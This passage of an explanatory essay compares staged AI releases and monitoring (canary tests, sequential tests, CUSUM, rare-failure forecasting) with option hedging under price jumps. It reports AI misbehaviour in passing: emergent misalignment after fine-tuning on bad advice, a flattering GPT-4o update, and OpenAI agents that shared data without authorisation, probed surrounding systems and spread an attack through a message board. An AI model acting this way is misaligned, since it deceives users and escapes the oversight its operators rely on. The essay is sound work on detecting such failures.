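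The same thing can happen when a deployed system gets worse. Suppose the online shop's assistant must get ten steps right to handle a refund, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. If its reliability on each step slips from 99% to 95% and then to 90%, the share of refunds it handles correctly falls from 90% to 60% and then to 35%. A manager who tracks only correctly handled refunds would see a collapse, even though reliability on each step has declined modestly.

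But improvement does not always look gradual under a finer measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It compared accuracy with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve markedly only after the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. Customers also experience results as pass or fail, because a refund is either right or wrong. The sceptics' argument therefore gives companies a reason to look for earlier warnings, but it does not show that the eventual harm would be gradual.

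Misbehaviour is especially hard to measure on a smooth scale. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If the alignment score of every coherent answer fell from 35 to 25, the misalignment rate would jump from 0% to 100%.

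Rao and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misaligned answers spiked soon after the first training on risky advice began, and just 40 safe examples seemed to eliminate them. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They also found that the abrupt turn in the model's internal parameters reported by earlier researchers did not consistently match the model's behaviour. These results are a good reason to distrust claims of a single tipping point, although the misalignment itself was real.

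Wang and colleagues provide the best example of an early warning that an ordinary test missed. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared in their test when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. But the "toxic persona" feature inside the model was already clearly more active when only 5% of the answers were bad and the test score was still zero. However, the researchers had first identified this feature by studying models that were already misaligned, so an engineer facing a new kind of fault would not know in advance which feature to watch.

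### Which incidents were jumps?

Grok's failure and Cloudflare's November outage were true jumps, and more frequent measurements beforehand would have shown nothing wrong. The GPT-4o update was also a jump, at least for each user who received it, because the old version had not been growing steadily more flattering. Its harm went beyond flattery, which makes it the closest public case to an update that changes many behaviours at once. Anthropic's routing fault was faint and unnoticed for weeks, then grew sharply after the load-balancing change.

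ChatGPT's increasing use of the word "goblin" was a gradual drift that OpenAI had measured early and dismissed. Use of "gremlin" had also risen, by 52%, and by March 2026 some users were complaining that "goblin" turned up in "almost every conversation", Gizmodo reported. OpenAI contrasts this slow growth with ordinary model bugs, which make a test score collapse and can be traced to a specific change.

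The Hugging Face incident began as drift that nobody was measuring. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems had also increased during training. A monitor that counted only unauthorised messages would have missed both increases.

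The spread in July was much faster, but it was not strictly a jump either. An hourly count would have shown the message board growing on the first night, more than two days before the attack took off, and OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company noticed the activity eight days after the agents first read files on Hugging Face's servers, and when a company needs days to react, a change that takes hours is as dangerous as a jump.

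## What can a small first stage detect?

A canary release reveals a fault only if the fault occurs while the canary is running and somebody can tell it apart from ordinary variation. Both conditions depend on how many conversations the canary group has.

### Waiting for a single failure

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in a fraction *p* of conversations, each independent of the others. The chance that a single conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

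*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a failure occurs with probability *p* per conversation, the number of conversations *n* must be about 3/*p* to give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, *n* is about 3 million. If 10,000 canary conversations pass without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 3,300.

Take a service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1% go to the canary.

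| Failure rate | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of one failure | Time needed on the canary | Failures after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 minutes | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 days | 10 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 8 years | 1 every 10 days |

If engineers wait 24 hours before widening the release, they will miss a one-in-a-million failure nine times out of ten. About ten users will then run into it on the first day of full release.

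The table's figures also depend on somebody recognising each failure. Nobody can read 10 million conversations a day, so companies use another model to grade them. Suppose the grader catches half of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000. With a one-in-a-million fault, the full service produces ten failures a day. The grader catches five and raises 1,000 false alarms, so staff have to read about 200 flagged conversations to find one real failure.

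A large company could handle that. But on the canary, the same grader raises ten false alarms a day and catches a real failure about once every 20 days. Comparing the canary with a control group hardly helps, because each group has about ten flags a day, give or take three, and one extra flag every 20 days is too few to distinguish from that variation.

### Checking results as they arrive

Most faults are more common than this, and engineers look for them by checking whether users of the new version complain more than the control group. An ordinary statistical test can limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%, but only if the engineers run it once, at a sample size they chose beforehand. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, explain that developers at Netflix often ran such tests repeatedly, hoping to catch faults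 early. Each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm, so five evenly spaced looks raise the risk from 5% to about 14%, and 20 looks raise it to about 25%.

Sequential tests let engineers check the results as often as they like. In the simplest kind, they track the probability of the ratings so far if the new version is worse by a given amount, divided by their probability if it is no different. This ratio starts at 1, rises with each complaint, and falls slightly with each conversation without one. If the new version is no different, the ratio has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the engineers can check it after every conversation and stop the rollout as soon as it reaches 20. They don't know in advance how bad a fault will be, so practical versions average the ratio over many possible sizes of fault.

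One of the main measures in Netflix's test is the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged while making the longest delays longer, which would mostly hurt people with slow connections. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole range of delays in the two groups. They also end the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter, because the test of a healthy release might otherwise never end. A related paper, *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), shortens canary tests by adjusting for known differences between devices.

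### Detecting a change that starts later

A fault can also start long after release. In a test that adds up all the evidence since launch, months of good ratings would then offset the new complaints and delay the alarm. CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in a 1954 paper, avoids this problem.

Suppose that 1.0% of rated conversations normally lead to a complaint, and engineers want to know quickly if the figure rises to 1.2%. They would proceed as follows:

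1. Start a score at zero.
2. After each complaint, add ln(0.012/0.010), or about 0.182.
3. After each conversation without a complaint, subtract ln(0.990/0.988), or about 0.002.
4. Whenever the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

One complaint raises the score about as much as 90 conversations without one lower it. The score therefore keeps falling back to zero at the normal rate of one complaint per 100 conversations, but climbs at the higher rate of one per 83. The fourth step prevents a long good record from hiding a new fault.

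The threshold determines how often the alarm goes off for no reason. Setting it at ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, gives roughly one false alarm per million conversations. The time to detect a real change is then approximately

*delay = ln(conversations between false alarms) / information per conversation*

The information per conversation is how much the score rises on average after the change. Here it is 0.012 × 0.1823 − 0.988 × 0.00202, or about 0.00019. The delay is therefore 13.8/0.00019, or roughly 73,000 rated conversations, by which point users have made about 870 complaints instead of the usual 730. If a tenth of the conversations on the canary described above were rated, collecting that many ratings would take about a week.

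Because the formula uses a logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 12,000 conversations to the delay. The size of the change affects the delay far more. If complaints jump from 1% to 2%, the delay falls to about 3,500 conversations, and if they jump to 10%, it falls to about 100. A busy service has that many conversations within minutes, so an abrupt change in something common is the easiest kind to detect, provided that somebody is counting it.

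Rare failures are much harder to detect than common ones. If we allow one false alarm per billion conversations, detecting a tenfold rise in failures takes about 140 conversations when the starting rate is 1%, but about 1.5 million when it is one in a million, even with a perfect grader. These numbers don't depend on how much harm each failure does. A canary can therefore detect a common, modest change, such as slightly more annoying answers, far sooner than a rare, severe one.

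### Staged rollouts that use sequential tests

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at the ride-hailing company Uber that gives a new feature to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users. The system runs a sequential test every hour and can stop or reverse the rollout when the test detects a problem. In trials, the researchers took a measure that normally stood at 70% and artificially shifted it by an average of 5% of its value. The system detected at least 97% of these shifts, after an average of 44 to 63 hours and 9,000 to 12,000 observations, depending on the data and the schedule. On the slower fixed schedule, detection took about two and a half days on average, by which time the feature had normally reached 20% of users.

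One person's repeat visits to an app tend to resemble one another. When the Uber team treated them as independent, the test raised too many false alarms, so they measured the variation between groups of users instead. The same problem would arise with a chatbot whose heaviest users supply many of the ratings. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a test may raise no alarm simply because the sample is too small. One of their schedules therefore sizes each stage by the number of observations needed to detect a fault of a given size.

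A canary can also do harm by rejecting good changes. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues simulated a system that retrains a prediction model when its data shift and tests each retrained model in two canary stages. In the first stage, the new model handles 20% of cases until the correct answers to 300 of them are known. In the second, it handles every case until another 600 answers are known, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The system rolls back if the new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupt. To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also have been right sufficiently more often than the old one in the cases that only one of them got right.

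The researchers tested this system on 13 streams of tabular data, including electricity prices, weather records and readings from insect sensors. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 streams and worsened it on only one. The canary had rejected many retrained models that would have been improvements. Rollback should be most useful when data is subtly corrupted. On such data the system did roll back, but it still did worse than simply retraining whenever the data seemed to shift.

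Small samples were part of the problem. The researchers calculated that detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy takes between 1,700 and 6,800 cases with known answers, depending on how often the two models disagree. The second stage had 600, enough to detect a difference of about two to three points.

These results don't carry over directly to chatbots. In the simulations, every wrong prediction counted equally, and the old model was often out of date, so keeping it led to many wrong predictions. The previous version of a chatbot usually still works, and one dangerous answer can matter more than thousands of slightly better ones. But the simulations give AI companies a reason to measure how many good updates their canary tests block, as well as how many bad ones.

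### Estimating failures before they happen

Developers can enlarge the sample without exposing more users by running a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives real inputs but its outputs have no effect. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Governed Capability Evolution* with upgrades to a simulated robot arm, and the shadow stage revealed 40% of the faults that isolated tests had missed. A company could run a new chatbot this way on all 10 million daily conversations, though it would take a lot of computing. But users would never reply to the new chatbot's answers, so the company would not learn how longer conversations with it develop.

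Another approach is to estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has yet observed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the fact that a model's answers vary. The same prompt may produce a refusal thousands of times and a dangerous answer once. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of failure, which engineers can measure by running it many times or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad answer. If the probabilities for *n* prompts are *p₁* to *pₙ*, the chance of at least one failure when each runs once is

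*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every conversation is equally risky. In practice, a few prompts often account for most of the risk, and a larger service will receive riskier prompts than a small test did.

Jones and colleagues predict the risk from prompts rarer than those in the test using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They take the ten riskiest prompts in the test, convert each prompt's probability *p* to the score −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extending the line gives the forecast.

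Suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in 10⁶ tries and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then fail about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could estimate this from a test of 1,000 prompts, none of which had yet produced a bad answer in ordinary use.

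The researchers tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole range of prompts. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary canary with no failures gives only an upper limit on the risk. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, still far fewer than a public service receives.

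Running each prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs needed by adjusting the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common. They then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of that order from 500 answers, whereas ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many.

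They also found that testing only one answer per prompt can be misleading. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

Newer methods target even rarer failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure, and does not use an altered model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion, which it breaks into a series of more likely steps. For example, nine successive steps with a one-in-ten chance each make a one-in-a-billion event. It also proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more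 heavily than overestimates.

All of these methods require developers to define a failure in advance and have some way of recognising it, so they would have been little help with one that nobody had thought of. The forecasts also depend on the choice of prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the riskiest wording. The team predicted the worst risks among prompts they had held back, but they had divided the reworded prompts at random, so nearly all of the held-back prompts probably had close variants in the set used to make the predictions. Predicting the risks from new kinds of users would be harder.

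### Failures that more canary traffic cannot reveal

A larger canary helps only if its conversations resemble later ones. Sadeghian and colleagues found that dividing traffic more evenly made their estimate of a model's accuracy 2.3 times as precise but did not improve the overall result on the electricity data. They concluded that even a precise measurement of a few hundred cases may be a poor guide to the next 10,000.

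Some failures depend on the date. If a shop's AI assistant mishandles the extended deadline for returning Christmas presents, a canary release in October will not reveal the failure, even if it includes half of all customers. Engineers can test for this by changing the date that the model receives, but only for dates they think of.

Some faults appear only under heavy load, which a canary with 1% of the traffic may never create. Engineers can simulate heavy traffic or send a few machines their full share of requests, but neither method will reproduce every shortage that arises when the whole service is busy.

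Attackers also pay more attention to a model that everyone uses. Instead of sending typical prompts, they search for wording that works, and once one of them publishes it, thousands of people can copy it the same day. A failure rate of one in 8 million among ordinary users is then a poor guide to how often the model will fail. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers, and they name adaptive attackers as an open problem. Red teams can search for such wording before release, but a small canary group gives little idea of how many people will search for it afterwards.

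The number of possible pairs of agents grows faster than the number of agents. About 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on the message board in July 2026, which makes roughly 719,000 possible pairs. A 1% canary would have contained 12 agents and 66 pairs, less than 0.01% of the total. If one agent in 1,000 discovers a cheat and shares it, a group of 12 probably won't contain such an agent, and if it does, only 11 others can copy the cheat.

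Finally, the evidence may arrive late. The thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o came quickly but measured the wrong thing, and better evidence is often slower. Someone who follows bad advice about medication may fall ill weeks later and never report it to the chatbot's developer. In the simulations by Sadeghian and colleagues, each correct answer arrived 800 cases late. The two canary stages took about 3,700 cases, including 1,600 spent waiting for answers. On the electricity data, the pattern seemed to shift about every 1,700 cases, so it could change twice before the canary stages ended.

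To catch slow faults, Microsoft's Gandalf system analyses roughly the past 30 days of data, alongside a quicker check of the hour before and after each deployment on each machine. When looking for the cause of a new fault, it gives more weight to recent releases. This is usually right, but it can make dormant faults harder to trace. The slower analysis also cannot limit how many people a fault reaches if the release has already finished. If harm takes 30 days to appear and a company moves from canary to full release after one day, every user will have had the new version for about four weeks before the first evidence appears.

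## Why can constant adjustment not protect against a jump in prices?

Once a change has reached every user, a company can only watch the service and react. People who sell stock options protect themselves similarly, by adjusting their position as the share price moves. Economists worked out decades ago that this protects the seller when the price moves gradually but not when it jumps.

### How the seller of an option hedges

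A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a fixed date. Suppose a share costs 100 and a trader sells a three-month call with a strike of 100. If the share ends at 130, the buyer pays 100 for a share worth 130, and the seller loses 30. If it ends below 100, the buyer lets the option lapse. The seller receives a fixed payment at the start and in return risks a loss with no upper limit.

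To reduce this risk, the seller needs a hedge, a position held so that its gains offset the losses of another. Owning a whole share would cover any rise, but the seller would then lose money in a fall. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes showed that the seller should own part of a share and keep changing the amount. If interest rates are zero, the option is worth

*C = S × N(d₁) − K × N(d₂)*

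where *d₁ = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T)* and *d₂ = d₁ − σ√T*. Here *S* is the share price, *K* the strike, *T* the time left in years, and *σ* the volatility, which measures how much the price typically moves in a year. *N(x)* is the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below *x*.

With a volatility of 20%, *d₁* is 0.05 and *d₂* is −0.05, so the option is worth 100 × 0.5199 − 100 × 0.4801, or 3.99. *N(d₁)* is also the number of shares to hold, in this case 0.52, because the option gains about 0.52 when the share gains 1. If the share rises to 110, the seller needs 0.84 shares, and if it falls to 90, only 0.16. The seller therefore buys as the price rises and sells as it falls, ending with a whole share if the buyer uses the option and with none if not. (Portfolio insurance, in which a fund sells shares as the market falls, works on the same principle.)

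The hedge is slightly wrong between adjustments. If the share rises by 1, the option gains 0.54 but the seller's 0.52 shares gain only 0.52, so the seller loses 0.02. If the share falls by 1, the shares lose 0.52 but the option loses only 0.50, so the seller again loses 0.02. A move of 2 costs the seller four times as much, about 0.08. However, the option also loses about 0.03 in value each trading day because less time is left, and the seller gains that amount. A typical daily move, about 1.26 points, costs the seller about the same. The seller therefore makes a small profit on calm days and a small loss on volatile ones, and on average the two cancel out.

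More frequent adjustment makes these errors smaller. If the seller adjusts *n* times over the life of the option, the error in each interval is proportional to 1/*n*. Some errors are gains and others are losses, so they add up to only about √*n* times a single error, and the total is proportional to 1/√*n*. In this example, a seller who adjusts once a day has a typical error of about 0.44. Adjusting four times a day halves it to 0.22, and adjusting 100 times a day cuts it to about 0.04. If trading cost nothing, the seller could make the error as small as desired.

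### What a jump does to the hedge

This argument needs the price to change only a little in any short interval. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, asked what happens when it sometimes changes a lot. His model of the share price is

*dS/S = (α − λk) dt + σ dZ + dq*

- *dS/S* is the proportional change in the price over a very short time, *dt*.
- *α* is the share's expected return per year, including the effect of jumps.
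- *λ* is the average number of jumps per year.
- *k* is the average proportional change in the price when a jump occurs.
- *σ dZ* is the ordinary movement, with *σ* the volatility between jumps and *dZ* a small random step that shrinks as the interval gets shorter.
- *dq* is the jump. It is zero nearly all the time, but when important news arrives the price is multiplied by a random number *Y*, and *dq* equals *Y* − 1.

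Suppose the price falls by 20% once every two years on average. Then *λ* is 0.5, *k* is −0.2 and *λk* is −0.1. To return 8% a year overall, the share has to rise at a rate of 18% a year between jumps.

Shorter intervals between adjustments reduce only the ordinary movement. With a volatility of 20%, the share typically moves 1.26 points in a trading day and about 0.06 points in a minute, but a 20-point jump is just as large when the interval is a minute as when it is a day.

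Suppose the share in the example falls suddenly from 100 to 80. The seller's 0.52 shares lose 10.40. The option drops from 3.99 to 0.04, which saves the seller 3.95. The net loss is 6.45, more than the seller received for the option. If the share had fallen to 80 in 20 quick steps of one point, and the seller had adjusted after each, the loss would have been about 0.26. With 200 steps of a tenth of a point, it would have been about 0.03. The total fall is the same in all three cases, but the seller can trade on the way down only in the last two.

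Holding a different number of shares doesn't solve the problem, because the value of a shareholding changes in a straight line with the share price, while the option's value follows a curve. The Black-Scholes hedge is the line that touches the curve at today's price. The seller can instead choose a line that also crosses the curve at a particular lower price, but no straight line matches the curve everywhere. The table compares the Black-Scholes hedge with a holding of 0.20 shares, chosen so that a fall in the share price to 80 causes no net gain or loss.

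| Share price moves suddenly from 100 to | Change in option's value | Seller's result with 0.52 shares | Seller's result with 0.20 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −3.95 | −6.45 | 0 |
| 90 | −3.28 | −1.92 | +1.30 |
| 99 | −0.50 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| 101 | +0.54 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| 110 | +6.97 | −1.77 | −4.99 |
| 120 | +16.16 | −5.76 | −12.21 |

The smaller holding covers the crash but leaves the seller badly exposed to a rise, and makes even an ordinary one-point rise cost the seller 17 times as much. With the usual hedge, the seller loses whichever way the share jumps. Merton proved that this happens because the option's value curves upward, and that the hedge remains risky even if the seller trades continuously.

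A later paper, Brodén and Tankov's *Tracking errors from discrete hedging in exponential Lévy models* (2010), separates the error caused by adjusting too seldom from the error that would remain even with continuous adjustment. For ordinary call options, the first still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* when prices can jump, where *n* is the number of adjustments. The second does not depend on *n*, so a seller who already adjusts every minute has little to gain from adjusting every second.

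No real price is continuous, since shares trade in whole cents and markets close at night. Merton thought it would be "pedantic" to reject the Black-Scholes method for that reason, because small gaps cause only small errors. The size of the error depends on how far the price can move before the seller can trade again. A ten-second fall with trades at every price on the way is a drift for a computer that adjusts every millisecond, but a jump for a person who adjusts once an hour.

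### Steady profits and rare losses

Merton also warned that the hedge would look better than it was. A seller who charges a fair price for the risk of jumps makes a small extra profit when no jump occurs, so sellers seem to earn excess returns and buyers seem to overpay. When a jump comes, the seller suffers a large loss, which on average cancels out the earlier profits.

If each jump costs the seller 6.45 and one occurs every two years on average, the seller should charge about 0.81 extra for a three-month option. About 88% of these options will expire without a jump. The seller has a 37% chance of going two years without a jump, and could easily mistake the steady profits for skill.

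Merton showed that assuming a higher volatility from the start would not fully protect the seller, whatever finite figure was used. Naik and Lee (1990), in *General Equilibrium Pricing of Options on the Market Portfolio with Discontinuous Returns*, measured how little it helps. They studied a trader who uses the Black-Scholes method to reproduce the payoff of a one-year option on the whole stock market, and who must add cash after every jump, up or down, to continue. With one jump a year on average and a typical jump size of 15%, the chance of having to add more than 1% of the market portfolio's starting value was at least 31%. Assuming a higher volatility lowered that figure only to 30%. The trader collected extra cash between jumps, but it accumulated slowly, and a jump could come in the first week.

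The size of the jumps mattered more than their frequency. In one set of calculations, the expected cost of the added cash was 56% of the hedge's starting value. It fell to 15% when jumps came a quarter as often, and to 8% when they were equally frequent but a third of the size. Frequent small jumps therefore cost less than rare large ones, which is awkward for a company that relies on canaries, because canaries find common, modest faults far sooner than rare, severe ones.

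### Which jumps can a seller cover?

*Pricing and Hedging in Jump Models* (Privault, 2026) explains that a seller can hedge exactly using only the share and cash in essentially two situations. In the first, the price never jumps. In the second, every jump is the same known percentage and the price has no ordinary random movement between jumps. The seller can then hedge perfectly against jumps with a holding like the 0.20 shares in the table, which matches the option at the one price to which the share can jump.

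If the price both moves gradually and jumps, the seller has to compromise. For jumps of a known proportional size *a*, the holding that minimises the average squared error is a weighted average of the hedge for gradual moves and the hedge for the jump, with weights *σ²* and *λa²* respectively. With a volatility of 20% and a 20% fall every two years, the weights are 0.04 and 0.02. For the option in the example, the seller would hold about 0.41 shares. A fall to 80 would then cost 4.30 instead of 6.45, but the seller would lose more from ordinary rises.

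A better remedy is to buy another option, because its value also follows a curve. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at the strike. In the example, the Black-Scholes formula prices a three-month put with a strike of 90 at 0.71. Suppose the seller of the call buys one and holds an extra 0.13 shares to balance it against small moves in the share price. If the share then falls suddenly to 80, the seller gains 0.64 instead of losing 6.45. A sudden rise to 120 would still cost the seller 3.77, so covering that would take another option.

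Naik and Lee calculated that even when the size of the jump is known, a trader needs at least three securities to cover both ordinary movements and jumps, so the share and cash are not enough. They also imagined a "jump-financing security" that would pay exactly the cash needed after each jump. A trader who held it could keep the usual hedge, but somebody else would have to sell it and bear the risk.

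Sellers of such protection usually want to be paid for that risk. *Jump risk premia in the presence of clustered jumps* (Liu, Packham and Sepp, 2025) compares the jumps implied by Bitcoin option prices with those that actually occurred. Between 2019 and 2023, the options often implied more jump risk than the price history did, in which case a buyer would have paid more than past jumps alone would justify. The put in the example would probably cost more than 0.71 in a market where people feared a crash.

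Economists call a market incomplete when the available securities can't reproduce every payoff. In a complete market, an option must cost the same as the hedge that reproduces it, because otherwise traders could make a riskless profit. Grigorian and Jarrow (2024) explain in *Filtration Reduction and Completeness in Jump-Diffusion Models* that in an incomplete market, many prices allow no riskless profit. To choose one, a trader has to make a further assumption, for example about which risks can be ignored.

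Merton assumed that jumps in different shares are independent. He had in mind events such as an oil discovery or a lost lawsuit, which affect one company and barely affect the rest. Suppose a trader sells 1,000 options on 1,000 such companies, each share jumps once every two years on average, and each jump costs the trader 6.45. Over three months, the trader can expect about 125 jumps, give or take 11, and a total loss of about 806, give or take 72. Charging 0.81 extra per option covers the expected loss, and a modest reserve covers most of the variation.

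If all 1,000 shares instead jump together, the average loss is the same, but the trader loses nothing in 88% of three-month periods and at least 6,450 in the other 12%. Selling more options only makes this worse. Naik and Lee studied options on the whole market because its jumps can't be diversified away. Copies of an AI model are more like shares that jump together than like Merton's, as the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed.

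### Jumps come in clusters

Merton's model also treats jumps as independent, so a crash today doesn't make one tomorrow more likely. In real markets, large moves tend to cluster. *Modeling Financial Contagion Using Mutually Exciting Jump Processes* (Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Laeven, 2010) reports that the US stock market moved by more than 5% on eight days between mid-September and mid-November 2008. It had done so on only sixteen other days since the Second World War.

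Their model lets the rate of jumps change over time:

*rate now = normal rate + the remaining effect of each past jump*

Each jump raises the rate of further jumps, in its own market and in others, and the effect then fades. Suppose the normal rate is one jump every two years, and a jump raises it to 25 a year for the following week. The chance of another jump during that week rises from about 1% to 38%, so a seller who has just taken one large loss is at much greater risk of a second. When Aït-Sahalia and colleagues fitted the model to six regions, they found that jumps in the United States spread quickly to most other markets, but they found much weaker evidence of spread in the other direction. They also point out that markets could often absorb the first jump in a crisis easily, and that most of the trouble comes from its amplification over the following hours or days.

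Liu and colleagues found similar clusters in Bitcoin, whose daily returns ranged from −30% to 20% between 2019 and 2024. The attack by OpenAI's agents spread in a similar way.

In *Riding Wavelets* (2024), Aubrun, Morel and colleagues looked for minute-by-minute price jumps in 301 US stocks from 2015 to 2022. They counted a price change as a jump if it was more than about four times the normal variation for that stock at that time of day. Of the 37,452 jumps they found, 43% happened in the same minute as a jump in at least one other stock. This probably understates how often jumps cluster, because the researchers kept only the first jump in each burst and left out shocks that hit more than 250 stocks at once.

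Only about 4.3% of the jumps came within three minutes of a recorded news item, and the researchers argue that many arise from feedback within the market itself. But the news records were incomplete. They omitted Nancy Pelosi's September 2019 announcement of an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, which coincided with the largest shared jump in the data, when 248 stocks moved in the same minute.

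Volatility can begin to rise as much as 75 minutes before some price jumps, according to earlier research cited by Aubrun and colleagues. A seller who watched only the price level would see nothing unusual, but one who also watched volatility might have time to buy protection or reduce the position. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o gave a similar early warning.

### What faster checks can and cannot do for AI

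More frequent checks can help an AI company end a failure sooner, but this reduces only the part of the loss that grows with reaction time. What is lost in the first instant remains lost even after the failure is reversed. The option seller's 6.45 is this kind of loss, because it occurs before the seller can make a single trade.

Suppose the online shop's assistant suddenly starts approving ten improper refunds a minute, each worth $50. If the manager checks every hour, the shop can lose $30,000 before anyone notices. If a program checks every minute and stops the assistant at once, the shop loses at most $500. But if the assistant sends the same 600 refunds in a single batch, the shop loses $30,000 no matter how often anyone checks. Both failures are equally sudden, but frequent checks can't limit the second because the assistant sends all the refunds in one step.

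A hedge also brings in money that offsets a loss, while monitoring can only stop the loss from growing. Like the put option, protection against the first instant of a failure has to be in place before the failure begins. Later sections consider what that could mean for AI.

Most of the AI failures described so far, however, resembled the stream of refunds more than the single batch. The harm from the GPT-4o update and from Anthropic's routing fault built up over days or weeks. Grok's behaviour changed abruptly, but its harm still built up with each post. If it posted at a steady rate, switching it off after one hour instead of 16 would have prevented about 94% of the posts it made after the update. xAI could therefore have prevented most of the harm by reacting within an hour, whereas an option seller who reacts an hour after a jump has already taken the full loss.

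## What happens when exposure grows as long as nothing goes wrong?

A company that releases a model in stages adds to its exposure every time a stage goes well, whereas the option seller has the same option to cover throughout. Some investment funds follow a similar rule, called constant proportion portfolio insurance, and economists have worked out how it fails.

### A rule that buys after gains and sells after losses

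The fund promises that its value will not fall below a floor. It keeps part of its money in shares and the rest in safe bonds, and the amount in shares follows the rule

*exposure = m × (portfolio value − floor)*

The difference between the portfolio's value and the floor is the cushion. The multiplier, *m*, is a fixed number greater than 1.

Suppose the portfolio is worth 100, the floor is 80, the multiplier is 4 and interest rates are zero. The cushion is 20, so the manager holds 80 in shares and 20 in bonds. If shares rise by 5%, the cushion grows to 24 and the manager raises the shareholding to 96. If shares instead fall by 10%, the cushion shrinks to 12 and the manager cuts the shareholding from 72 to 48. A second fall of 10% takes the cushion to 7.2, and a third takes it to 4.3. Each fall removes 40% of the remaining cushion, so the cushion never quite runs out.

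If share prices suddenly fall by more than 25%, the 80 in shares drops below 60 and the whole portfolio drops below its floor of 80 before the manager can sell anything. For any multiplier *m*, the critical fall between two adjustments is 1/*m*, because a 1% fall in share prices removes *m*% of the cushion. Investors call this gap risk, the risk that a price falls past a protective level before they can reduce their position.

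Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, point out that ignoring gap risk leads to an absurd result. If prices never jump and the manager trades continuously, the floor holds whatever the multiplier, so the manager could raise the expected return without limit by choosing a larger multiplier. Frequent trading does help against ordinary declines. In simulations published by the Society of Actuaries (2017), a fund that adjusted daily did better in falling markets than funds that adjusted weekly or monthly, but the simulated prices contained no jumps.

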